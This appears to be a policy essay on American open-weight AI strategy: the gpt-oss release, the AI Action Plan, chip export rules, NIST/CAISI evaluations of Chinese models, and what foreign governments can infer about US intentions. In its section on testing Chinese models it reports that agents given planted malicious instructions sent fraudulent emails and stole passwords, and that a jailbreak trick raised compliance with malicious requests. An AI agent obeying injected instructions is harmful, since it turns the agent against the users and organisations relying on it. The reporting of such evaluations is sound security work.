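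The same officials excluded open-weight models from Chinese developers, even if an American company runs them. The ban depends on who "developed" the model, so it is less clear how it applies to an American adaptation of a Chinese model, such as Perplexity's retrained R1. In both rules, the department is concerned with who is responsible for the package. A ministry that buys one will depend on an American supplier for support, which it could avoid by downloading the weights and running the model itself.

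Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the call closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department had by then renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". The selected groups get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but no guarantee of finance, a licence or a sale. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counted 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one group.

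A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular deal. They need to supply only the layers the customer wants, which better suits a buyer who already has an open model and needs only chips or security. The new route does not address the criticism by Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), who warned the administration in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

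### Chip controls and the fear of helping China

In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House also said it wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Its recommendations for doing so concern hardware. Officials proposed using location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling, watching more closely how foreign buyers use the chips, and controlling both chip-making machines and their components. They also recommended that Washington consider penalties, including tariffs, if allies sold China what American companies could not.

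Sharing models while restricting chips can be a consistent policy. A Chinese company that downloads gpt-oss still needs chips to serve it to millions of users or to train a successor. But each American release gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of the restricted chips. The White House did not explain how it weighed this loss against the influence it hoped to gain.

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Policymakers had criticised Meta over the reported Chinese military use of Llama. Officials were also disturbed that American startups were using DeepSeek's models. Chinese use of Llama is a reason for American companies to publish less, but American use of DeepSeek is a reason to publish more, so that startups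 have a good alternative. The White House chose more publication, an approach that Semafor called "more the merrier". None of its five actions would prevent China from obtaining an American open model.

The administration kept to this division between models and chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security finally rescinded the Biden administration's diffusion rule, including its control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The replacement rule tightened access to chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence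 Technology* (2026), the bureau said it still wanted the world to adopt American technology.

A ministry in Jakarta can download gpt-oss-120b without permission, but it may need an American licence for new data-centre chips to run it on. The smaller gpt-oss-20b avoids this problem because it can run on a laptop, though it is less capable.

### Testing Chinese models

The White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In a separate recommendation, it asked CAISI to look for security flaws and hidden backdoors, and to compare the abilities and adoption of American and foreign models. Lambert took the request for tests as a sign that an immediate ban on Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely. He also feared that judging models by national values would get mixed up with the American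 argument over "woke AI". He wanted American models to win by being more useful.

CAISI published its first evaluation under these instructions on 30 September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini matched DeepSeek's best model at 35 per cent lower cost.

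The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions for them to come across as they worked. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents running leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The hijacking result matters more to a ministry using the model, because the ministry would be the victim and because users can remove an open model's refusals anyway.

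Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". That was true of the best American models, but they were closed. CAISI's scores look different for models that a foreign government could download. The figures below, in per cent, come from a follow-up, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which NIST published in December 2025 after Moonshot released that open-weight model.

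| Test | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

CAISI reported eight such tests in all. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven, and DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on six. The Chinese models are much larger and need more hardware, so gpt-oss could still be the better choice for an office with one chip. But the White House had called for "leading" American open models, and gpt-oss did not lead in ability according to the government's own figures.

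CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much such results can depend on language. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An Arabic-speaking ministry would have less reason for concern than the headline finding suggested. CAISI's testers deserve credit for publishing the breakdown, but NIST also describes the centre as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and a foreign reader could fairly hold that against it.

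By August 2026, CAISI had issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to an article in Just Security. But that month the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had only an acting director and that instability was affecting its work on Chinese models.

Tests of political bias are also less informative about open models than about closed ones, because users can change an open model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, which developers distilled from it, answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A foreign government that downloads an American model "founded on American values" can likewise retrain it to express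 different values.

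## How the company's move and the government's were connected

OpenAI released gpt-oss thirteen days after the White House called for leading American open models. The company and the government may have responded separately to Chinese competition. OpenAI may have persuaded officials to support open models, or officials may have persuaded OpenAI to release one. They may also have planned both moves together. Each explanation implies different dates, documents and contacts.

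| Account | Dates | Documents | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate responses to China | Both sides start to move after DeepSeek's R1, in either order | Each side has its own reasons, some of them written down before R1 | Routine ones |
| OpenAI shaped the policy | OpenAI makes its request before officials write the passage on open models | The Action Plan contains ideas from OpenAI that officials had not met elsewhere | OpenAI reaches the drafters while they can still change the text |
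| The policy shaped OpenAI's release | OpenAI learns what officials want before it decides | Internal OpenAI papers give the policy as a reason | Officials ask for a release or offer something in return |
| Joint planning | Each side sets or moves its date to suit the other | Shared drafts or matching announcements | Meetings about the release before OpenAI makes it public |

More than one account can be partly true. OpenAI could have decided to publish a model for commercial reasons and still let officials influence the date or the press release.

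### The order of events

President Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan, as Good Morning America noted. That set a deadline of 22 July, and the White House published the plan a day late, on 23 July. OpenAI released its open-weight models on 5 August, after abandoning targets in June and mid-July. Each date can be explained without the other, and their closeness could also be chance. If OpenAI had been equally likely to launch on any day from June to September, it would have had about a 22 per cent chance of launching within thirteen days of the plan.

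If the two moves had been planned together, the planners would probably have chosen better dates. OpenAI's mid-July target would have put gpt-oss about a week ahead of the Action Plan, and the actual release missed the plan's launch event, which a new American open model would have suited well. The event featured the president, the vice-president and five cabinet secretaries, according to Statecraft's interview with one of the drafters, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. OpenAI gave a safety reason for its delay of 11 July, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for it. A suspicious reader could still find it convenient that the delay moved the release from before the plan to after it.

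The finished Action Plan came too late to cause OpenAI's decision, though officials could have hinted at it earlier. OpenAI was already discussing an open model when, on 6 February, the White House asked for public comments on the plan. ML Strategies (2025), a government-relations firm, noted that officials had listed open-source development among their topics of interest, along with chips, data centres and procurement. So when OpenAI announced its open model on 31 March, it knew that the administration was thinking about the subject. That may have encouraged OpenAI, but it is a much weaker influence than a request.

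Officials knew about OpenAI's plans eleven weeks before they published the Action Plan. On 8 May, Altman told a Senate committee that OpenAI would release an open model that summer and that it would help the world adopt American technology, as reported in Washington Technology's *US dominance in AI needs to occur at every component layer* (2025). He added that influence "comes from people adopting U.S. products and services up and down the stack". When Senator Ted Budd raised DeepSeek's appeal to developers, Altman agreed that the United States had to lead in both open and closed models, according to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2025). OpenAI was therefore already presenting its model as a national asset, and officials could expect at least one prominent American release when they called for more.

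The government's reasons for moving are harder to infer from the dates, because DeepSeek published R1 on the day Trump took office. Officials' new enthusiasm for open models could have come from the shock of R1, the new administration's dislike of restrictions, or both.

### What OpenAI asked for in March

OpenAI had a formal opportunity to influence the plan. On 13 March it sent OSTP fifteen pages of proposals signed by Lehane (2025), who called open versus closed models "a false choice". He argued that America needed both because together they would encourage "the building of AI on American rails", and that making open models available to developers abroad would strengthen America's advantage.

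Lehane wrote two sentences about open models, in a section on export controls. OpenAI (2025) left them out of its public summary of the proposals, which had headings for regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. A company trying hard to change federal policy on open models would have written more about them.

Officials had also heard these ideas before. OpenAI (2024) had told NTIA a year earlier, during the Biden administration, that the best American AI ecosystem "will include both" open weights and paid access. NTIA had made the geopolitical case for open models in its own report. Biden's White House had used the phrase "American rails" in January 2025, two months before Lehane did, so the phrase is not evidence that OpenAI supplied the government's vocabulary.

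Comparing OpenAI's wider requests with what officials did provides little evidence that the company shaped the policy on open models.

| OpenAI's request | What officials did | Evidence of OpenAI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Make open models readily available to developers abroad | Endorsed open models in the Action Plan | Weak, since NTIA and Meta had made the same case |
| Test foreign models for back doors and malign influence | Gave the task to CAISI | Weak, since Anthropic also wanted the government to test foreign models |
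| Have AI companies provide computing power to public universities | Recommended asking companies to share it through NAIRR | Weak, since the NAIRR pilot was already running |
| Keep the diffusion rule's three tiers, but move more countries into the top one and end country limits on computing power | Announced in May that they would rescind the whole rule | Mixed, since the limits went but so did the tiers |
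| Consider barring Chinese equipment and some Chinese models from data centres in top-tier countries | Recommended tests of Chinese models | None |
| Protect the right to train on copyrighted works | Left copyright out of the Action Plan | None in the plan, though Trump took the companies' side in a speech that day |

Lehane's proposed ban was limited to data centres in favoured countries, and to models that violated users' privacy and created security risks. He listed it among measures that security requirements "could include". But he also compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure. OpenAI wanted a harder line on Chinese models in March than the White House took in July. The Commerce Department came closer to OpenAI's position in 2026, when it excluded Chinese open-weight models from its export packages.

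OpenAI gave the government permission to reuse its text "without attribution", apparently in a standard declaration. Officials could therefore have copied from the submission without saying so, but they used neither "false choice" nor "American rails" in the passage on open models.

If any company influenced that passage, it was more likely Meta. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models. Meta warned that export controls on such models would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Officials also wrote about global standards in July, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because NTIA had already made much the same case.

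### DeepSeek as an argument for older policies

Platformer also observed that OpenAI and Meta were both citing DeepSeek in support of policies they had wanted before the company became well known. Meta wanted the freedom to publish weights, and OpenAI wanted the government to protect training on copyrighted works. Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American companies could not, the race was "effectively over". Anthropic cited R1 too, but it asked that the government be able to evaluate new models quickly.

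This complicates the claim that both American moves were responses to China. If companies can cite the same Chinese model to support such different requests, a mention of DeepSeek is poor evidence of what a company cares about. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. The company praised open weights in 2024 but released no open language model that year, and it committed to one only after R1 had given developers a strong free alternative.

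The similarity between OpenAI's language and the government's is not good evidence of coordination either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and AI companies both cite rivalry with China to oppose regulation, because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Two parties with that shared interest would sound alike without consulting each other. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Altman and three other technology executives urged senators at the May hearing to take a hands-off approach. Consumer advocates complained in July that the Action Plan in effect let technology companies write their own rules. That complaint may be fair for other parts of the plan, but OpenAI's submission gives it little support on open models.

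### Data centres abroad and contracts at home

OpenAI and the government did work together on other projects. On 7 May OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with foreign governments "in coordination with the US government". OpenAI would help a partner country build data centres, provide its citizens with a customised ChatGPT and raise money for local start-ups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI hoped to reach ten agreements in the first phase.

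The first agreement, later that month, was for a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it had developed the deal "in close coordination with the U.S. government", and it thanked President Trump for making it possible. It made no comparable statement about gpt-oss. If officials had helped to plan that release, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to thank them as well. It might have kept quiet because some foreign developers would be wary of a model that the US government had helped to launch, but it openly advertised the models as a way of building on "US-led rails".

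OpenAI for Countries did not include open weights in May, although OpenAI had announced its open model five weeks earlier. OpenAI added gpt-oss to the programme on 5 August. It described the models as an incentive for "swing states", meaning countries that might build on either American or Chinese technology, and called AI models "a form of soft power". This also made commercial sense because a government that started with free weights might later buy data-centre services or ChatGPT. The sequence suggests OpenAI found a diplomatic use for a model it already intended to release.

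Federal contracts gave OpenAI another reason to please the administration. Lehane complained in the March submission that security approval for cloud services took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. He asked for faster security clearances and for funding to build custom models trained on classified data. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

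But in July the department made awards of the same size to Google, xAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had published no open-weight language model. Releasing weights was evidently not required for a contract. Agencies did not need a public release either, since OpenAI could install the custom models on their premises under a private contract. OpenAI may have used patriotic language partly because it hoped for federal business, but that hope does little to explain why it published a model.

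### Dean Ball and the drafting of the Action Plan

The most visible personal link between the two sides is Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Action Plan at OSTP and joined OpenAI a year later. His role in the plan is disputed. In *Biography*, Ball describes himself as the "primary staff drafter", and he told Statecraft soon after leaving government that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. This gave him some power, because the person holding the pen decided between agencies' incompatible changes. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), published by his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, refers only to his "co-authorship". Three unnamed officials told the New York Post that Ball had exaggerated his role. SmarterX relayed their description of him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas colleagues regularly ignored.

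The evidence from before the quarrel favours Ball. When he left in August 2025, Kratsios, the head of OSTP, publicly thanked him for "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan", as Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, also credits him with most of the drafting, though the group has no wish to flatter him. The officials who disagree spoke anonymously after he had joined OpenAI, and Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported open hostility to him within the administration in July 2026. Ball probably wrote much of the draft, but Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan and could have rejected what he wrote.

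Ball joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, about a month after the deadline for comments and two weeks after OpenAI announced its open model. He told Statecraft that by late April the text was about 75 per cent similar to the published version, and that he had done most of the research before entering government. OSTP had received just over 10,000 comments, and Ball found a small number extremely useful, such as proposals on power for data centres. He may have drawn on OpenAI's submission, but he had plenty of other material.

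The agencies were another source. Ball sent each agency the paragraphs and recommendations that concerned it, and the Commerce Department received almost the whole plan. NTIA is part of Commerce, so the officials who had studied open weights in 2024 could have commented on the new passage.

OpenAI hired Ball too late for the job itself to have affected the plan. He returned to his think tank in August 2025 and started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026, as head of a new team working on policy for the most advanced AI. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that OpenAI had approached him about the role.

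The passage on open models is weak evidence that Ball favoured OpenAI in the hope of a later job there. It helped Meta at least as much as OpenAI, and its recommendation to encourage adoption also covered businesses that chose Qwen. Ball also had some sympathy for open models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source", though he thought the economics "pretty rough".

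A remark in the newsletter post is more ambiguous. Ball wrote that he had spoken "extensively with OpenAI leadership over the years", but did not say whether this included his four months in government or whether they had discussed open models.

### What the Action Plan changed

The Action Plan most clearly affected how OpenAI described the release. In its policy statement of 5 August, OpenAI praised the White House for emphasising open-weight models and said it had designed its own "to align with US policy priorities". Given the dates, OpenAI cannot have designed the models around the plan. OpenAI then quoted its "false choice" sentence from March as proof that it had been consistent, presenting itself as both a follower of the policy and an early advocate of it.

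Ball told Statecraft that other companies had also begun to announce that their actions were aligned with the Action Plan. He said this was "probably" flattery, but he was pleased because he thought a government should lead by giving others a direction to follow. In a letter to OSTP that October, OpenAI (2025) again praised the plan, welcoming its attention to chips, data, talent and energy, and commended the office for consulting people across the industry.

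Meta's behaviour suggests that the White House's endorsement of open models had little influence on what companies released. Meta had lobbied for open models much harder than OpenAI had and got the support it wanted, yet it moved towards closed models later in 2025.

### The accounts that survive

The two decisions are best explained as separate responses to Chinese competition. OpenAI had commercial reasons to answer R1 and Qwen, and it committed to a release before the government had taken a position. Officials could draw on arguments that NTIA had made before R1, and on submissions from several companies. Still, OpenAI knew that officials were considering open models, and officials knew that OpenAI was building one. Each could expect the other's move to make its own more useful.

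OpenAI may have slightly influenced the Action Plan's wording or officials' confidence that American companies would supply open models. The policy influenced how OpenAI presented gpt-oss and perhaps its decision to offer the models through OpenAI for Countries. There is good evidence that the company and the government planned the Abu Dhabi data centres together, but none so far that they did so for gpt-oss.

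Missing evidence could change this assessment. The most useful documents would be OpenAI's internal papers from February and March 2025, when it went from discussing an open model to announcing one. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman made the 2022 email public, but no similar record of those weeks appears to be public. Ball's figure of 75 per cent describes the whole Action Plan, so drafts of the plan would be needed to show when officials wrote the passage on open models. Calendars and messages from March to July would show whether OpenAI discussed the release with OSTP.

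Even a full set of government records might leave gaps. Ball told Statecraft that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request such records, strongly affects what federal employees do and do not say. A message in which an official asked OpenAI to wait until after the Action Plan would make joint planning much more credible. An OpenAI paper from February that discussed only the loss of developers to Qwen and DeepSeek would make it less credible.

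## What a foreign government can infer when a company and its government agree

In August 2025, a ministry in Warsaw or Manila could see that the American government had called for open models and that OpenAI had published two of them thirteen days later. It could not see OpenAI's internal papers or the drafts of the AI Action Plan. If the government and the company were both responding to Chinese competition, as seems likely, the ministry could infer less from their agreement than it might expect, and how much less depended on what it wanted to know.

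### Three American intentions

The US government might intend to spread American models abroad so that other countries build on them, or to hold China back by denying Chinese developers what they need to make strong AI. It might also be willing to accept limits on American AI for safety, for example by agreeing with other states not to build or release certain systems. It could hold all three intentions at once, though they would sometimes conflict.

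The two moves are good evidence that US officials and OpenAI wanted American models to spread. Both said so, and a free licence directly helps the models spread. The ministry would still not know how long this aim would last, or what the government would give up for it.

The moves toward open-weight models are poor evidence of a wish to hold China back, because a Chinese laboratory can download gpt-oss as easily as a Polish ministry can. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, judged that Trump's AI action plan would spread American technology even at the risk of some capabilities reaching China, according to WorldECR's *Trump’s AI action plan signals shift ‘from guardrails to greenlights’* (2025). Officials' recommendations on chips are much better evidence of a wish to hold China back. Alibaba would also suffer if foreign developers left Qwen for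 gpt-oss, but it would still be able to build models.

These moves show very little about whether Washington would agree to safety limits. OpenAI postponed its release to run more tests, but it had set the threshold itself, so the delay is evidence only about the company. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) pointed out that the plan did not go as far as calling for global collaboration on AI safety or security. An article in Just Security described American policy under Trump as more vocal in support of open source and exports while playing down safety. None of this proves that Washington would refuse every limit, since a government could welcome the release of a model the size of gpt-oss and still agree to restrict far more powerful ones.

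China's safety concerns include what the United States would do with powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how Washington could convince its adversaries that it would never use such systems to threaten their survival. Releasing a free model that runs on one data-centre chip does not help answer that question.

The ministry's remaining question is therefore whether the first intention, to spread American models, belongs to the American state or only to some American companies.

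### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the ministry considers two hypotheses. Under H1, the American state has its own strategy of spreading open models and would keep to it even if doing so hurt American companies. Under H2, the state backs whatever its companies already want. The ministry starts with no view either way, so it gives each a probability of 0.5.

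It then reads the AI Action Plan. It thinks that a government with a strategy would probably publish such a passage on open models, and sets the probability at 0.8 under H1. A government that followed its companies might have listened to those with closed models, so the ministry sets the probability at 0.4 under H2. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence on the odds:

new odds of H1 to H2 = old odds × (probability of the evidence under H1 ÷ its probability under H2)

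The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2. The odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability of H1 rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

Thirteen days later OpenAI releases gpt-oss. The ministry puts the probability of this release at 0.6 under H1 and 0.3 under H2, again a ratio of 2, so the odds rise to 4:1 and the probability of H1 to 0.80. Two pieces of evidence, neither very strong, seem to have made the ministry fairly confident that there is an American strategy.

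The second step is sound only if the release was still twice as likely under H1 after the ministry accounted for everything else it knew, including the success of DeepSeek and Qwen. If Chinese competition made OpenAI equally likely to publish a model whether or not the state had a strategy, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the release leaves the probability of H1 at 0.67.

Commentators at the time also traced the release to DeepSeek, for example in Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) and in Interconnected's *From DeepSeek R1 to gpt-oss*, a blog post from the day of the release.

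Another, simpler reason to doubt the ratio of 2 is that OpenAI is a private company. Its release is evidence of a state strategy only if a government with such a strategy would have made the release more likely, by asking for it, paying for it or encouraging it. Officials had probably encouraged OpenAI somewhat by taking an interest in open models, but there is no sign that they did more. A ratio slightly above 1 seems about right.

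The plan itself presents the same difficulty. The Diplomat (2025) attributed the government's support for open models to Chinese advances, especially DeepSeek's. If even a government without a strategy would have written much the same passage in response to those advances, then 0.4 is too low.

| What the ministry assumes | Ratio for the plan | Ratio for the release | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
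| The plan and the release are independent evidence | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Officials made the release slightly more likely | 2 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Chinese competition fully explains the release | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It also raises the plan's probability under H2 to 0.7 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.53 |

The same two events could therefore leave the ministry's view almost unchanged or make it fairly confident that there was a strategy. Further examples of agreement would not help much. If another American company released an open model that autumn and officials praised it, Chinese competition could explain that too.

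### When the interests conflict

H1 and H2 lead to the same behaviour as long as companies want what the strategy requires. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968), an article on how states misread one another. Before the German invasion of Norway, Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards the Norwegian coast. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would at first have taken the same course. Jervis thought the British should have been less sure of their guess, though he did not consider it foolish.

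An observer can choose between the theories only with evidence that one of them cannot explain. Jervis's other example was Hitler. His demands for areas with German populations could have come from either a limited aim of uniting all Germans or an unlimited ambition. The takeover of Czechoslovakia did not fit the limited aim, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him.

The ministry would get useful evidence from a case in which American companies stood to lose from the government's support for open models. Suppose the largest developers decide that free models are hurting their sales and ask officials to withdraw that support. The ministry might put the probability that the government refuses at 0.7 under H1 but only 0.1 under H2. Its starting probability is 0.67.

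If the government refuses, the likelihood ratio is 7, the odds go from 2:1 to 14:1, and the probability of H1 rises to 0.93. If the government gives way, which has a probability of 0.3 under H1 and 0.9 under the alternative, the odds fall to 2:3 and the probability of H1 drops to 0.40. With these numbers, the ministry would consider the two outcomes equally likely beforehand, so it can be sure that it will revise its view substantially but can't know in which direction.

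Real conflicts are harder to interpret, partly because American companies do not all want the same thing. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a harder line on Chinese models than the White House took in July. This could mean that the government was resisting its companies, but a defender of H2 could say that officials had listened to the many American start-ups that were building on Qwen and would have disliked a ban. To test H2 properly, the ministry has to decide in advance which companies' wishes count, because some company will always have wanted whatever the government did.

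A foreign government also has to consider each US policy separately. US controls on advanced chips have cost American chipmakers sales in China. That is some evidence that the US government will accept commercial losses to hold China back, but not that it would accept them to keep supplying the Philippines with open models.

### Why agreement might add credibility

So far the agreement between OpenAI and the White House looks almost worthless as evidence. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a more favourable view of such agreement. The study examines how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, the combination of public and private messages and actions can be a powerful source of costly signals, which an actor with different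 intentions would lose too much by imitating.

This is plausible for open models because the government relies on companies to build and publish them, and companies can publish only if the government allows it. In 2024 the ministry had reason to worry about both companies and government, since most of the strongest American developers kept their models closed and NTIA had left open the possibility of restrictions. By August 2025 it knew that the White House favoured publication and that OpenAI would publish at least one strong model. Each fact reduced a different risk to the ministry's supply, even if Chinese competition caused both.

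The example with H1 and H2 leaves out this benefit because it covers only motive. A ministry that mainly wants to know whether it will get another model next year may not care who wants to supply it. It might even prefer H2, because a company that profits from giving models away has a reason to continue under any president, while a government strategy can end when officials change. The ministry would then need to watch the market more closely than it watches the White House.

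But CSET's researchers were writing about commitments, where the sender of a costly signal is worse off if it backs down or breaks a promise. Agreement between a company and its government can make a promise more believable, but OpenAI and the White House had promised very little. OpenAI had not promised a second model, and officials had left releases "fundamentally up to the developer", so neither would have broken its word if OpenAI published nothing more and the White House did nothing about it.

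CSET also warned that companies' interests may conflict with those of their home country and that officials may misread signals when they lack context. A foreign ministry would need to know a lot about OpenAI's business to tell which parts of the release served American policy.

### Which goal, and whose

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), Brandon Yoder of the Australian National University argues that reassuring another state is usually harder than bargaining with it. A state that wants to reassure another tries to show that their goals are compatible, while a state bargaining over something both want tries to show how much it cares and may exaggerate the conflict to get a better deal. One reason he gives for the difficulty of reassurance is issue ambiguity, meaning that the observer cannot tell which of several goals a cooperative action serves.

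Yoder's main example is China's pursuit of control in the South China Sea. China may want the natural resources, a stronger military position, control over shipping or the fulfilment of a national claim. The United States cares a great deal about shipping and the military balance, and much less about the resources or the claim. The same Chinese patrol is therefore alarming or fairly unimportant depending on a motive that Washington cannot observe. Yoder compared this to an equation with more than one unknown. The observer does not know what the other state wants on the issue the observer cares about most, or how much the other state cares about that issue compared with others.

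The American turn to open models could be intended to increase American companies' sales, help start-ups at home, gain influence abroad or defeat Alibaba. The Philippine government might care most about whether the United States would one day use Philippine dependence on American technology to put pressure on it. It could infer little about that from a policy meant to defeat Alibaba or help start-ups in California.

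When a company and its government agree, a foreign ministry faces another unknown, because it must also ask whose goal the action serves. Extending Yoder's comparison with algebra shows the problem. Let *s* be how strongly the state wants open models, and *c* the strength of the commercial interest. When both favour publication, the ministry sees only their combined effect, say *s* + *c* = 10. That fits a strong state interest and a weak commercial one (9 and 1) as well as the reverse. A second move with the same cause gives 2*s* + 2*c* = 20, which is the same equation doubled. If the two interests then conflict and the ministry sees the state's prevail by 4, it also has *s* − *c* = 4, and can work out that *s* is 7 and *c* is 3. A ministry can't measure motives this precisely, but the example shows why it could learn more from one conflict than from many agreements.

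Statements of motive do not reliably show whether a company acted for commercial or national reasons. Yoder argued that states seeking to reassure others have an incentive to attribute their unwelcome actions to goals the audience cares little about, and their welcome actions to the goals it cares about most. OpenAI similarly varied its message by audience, stressing democratic values to governments and sales to the business press. Both messages may have been sincere, but a foreign government that heard only the one meant for governments would overestimate the national motive.

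In Yoder's theory, a state tries to reassure only those who can protect themselves in ways that hurt it. Poland and the Philippines cannot do much damage to the United States, but they can adopt Qwen or pay a French company, so the theory applies to them in a mild form. It applies less well to China, since a White House that titled its plan "Winning the Race" was probably not trying to persuade China that their goals were compatible. Yoder also thinks that issue ambiguity is a smaller problem between open rivals, because each gains by making clear what it wants most. The ambiguity of the American moves was therefore probably a greater problem for US partners than for China.

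Another reason he gives for caution is that a state may cooperate because others constrain it, and stop when the constraint is gone. He had rising powers in mind, such as China when it still needed American markets. In 2025 free Chinese models constrained American companies and officials, because a developer who disliked the terms of an American model could use a Chinese one instead. If Chinese models fell far behind, or if allied governments banned them, American companies would have less reason to give their own away, so their releases under competition are weak evidence of how they would behave without it.

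Patell and Guest add that a government's aims can change because different people come to power or because the same people change their minds. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a ministry that builds a tax or health service on an American model may expect to run it beyond that date.

Neither argument means that the ministry should assume the worst. Yoder points out that in the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the Americans than to the British. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' goals turned out to be largely compatible on the wider questions that Britain cared about. A British official who had inferred general hostility from the quarrels would have been wrong.

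### Seeing more coordination than there was

Jervis suggested in his ninth hypothesis that observers facing this kind of uncertainty tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". They see the finished policy but not the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind it, so they look for a rational plan to explain it. They do this even though they know that no such plan would explain their own government's policies.

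In the late 1880s, for example, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, so it grew more suspicious. Domestic rivals can make a similar assumption. Jervis cited a finding that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined than their own.

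An observer with this habit would see that gpt-oss came out thirteen days after the AI Action Plan and conclude that someone had arranged it. In the worked example, they would count the release as a second sign of a state strategy and arrive at 0.80 or higher. OpenAI missed deadlines in June and July, which is good evidence against joint planning, but Jervis expected outsiders to overlook details like this.

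Washington was less united than its plan made it look. One sign was the misgivings about China that Semafor reported among officials. The Council on Foreign Relations asked seven of its experts to examine the plan, and reported that some experts believed other White House policies could derail parts of it.

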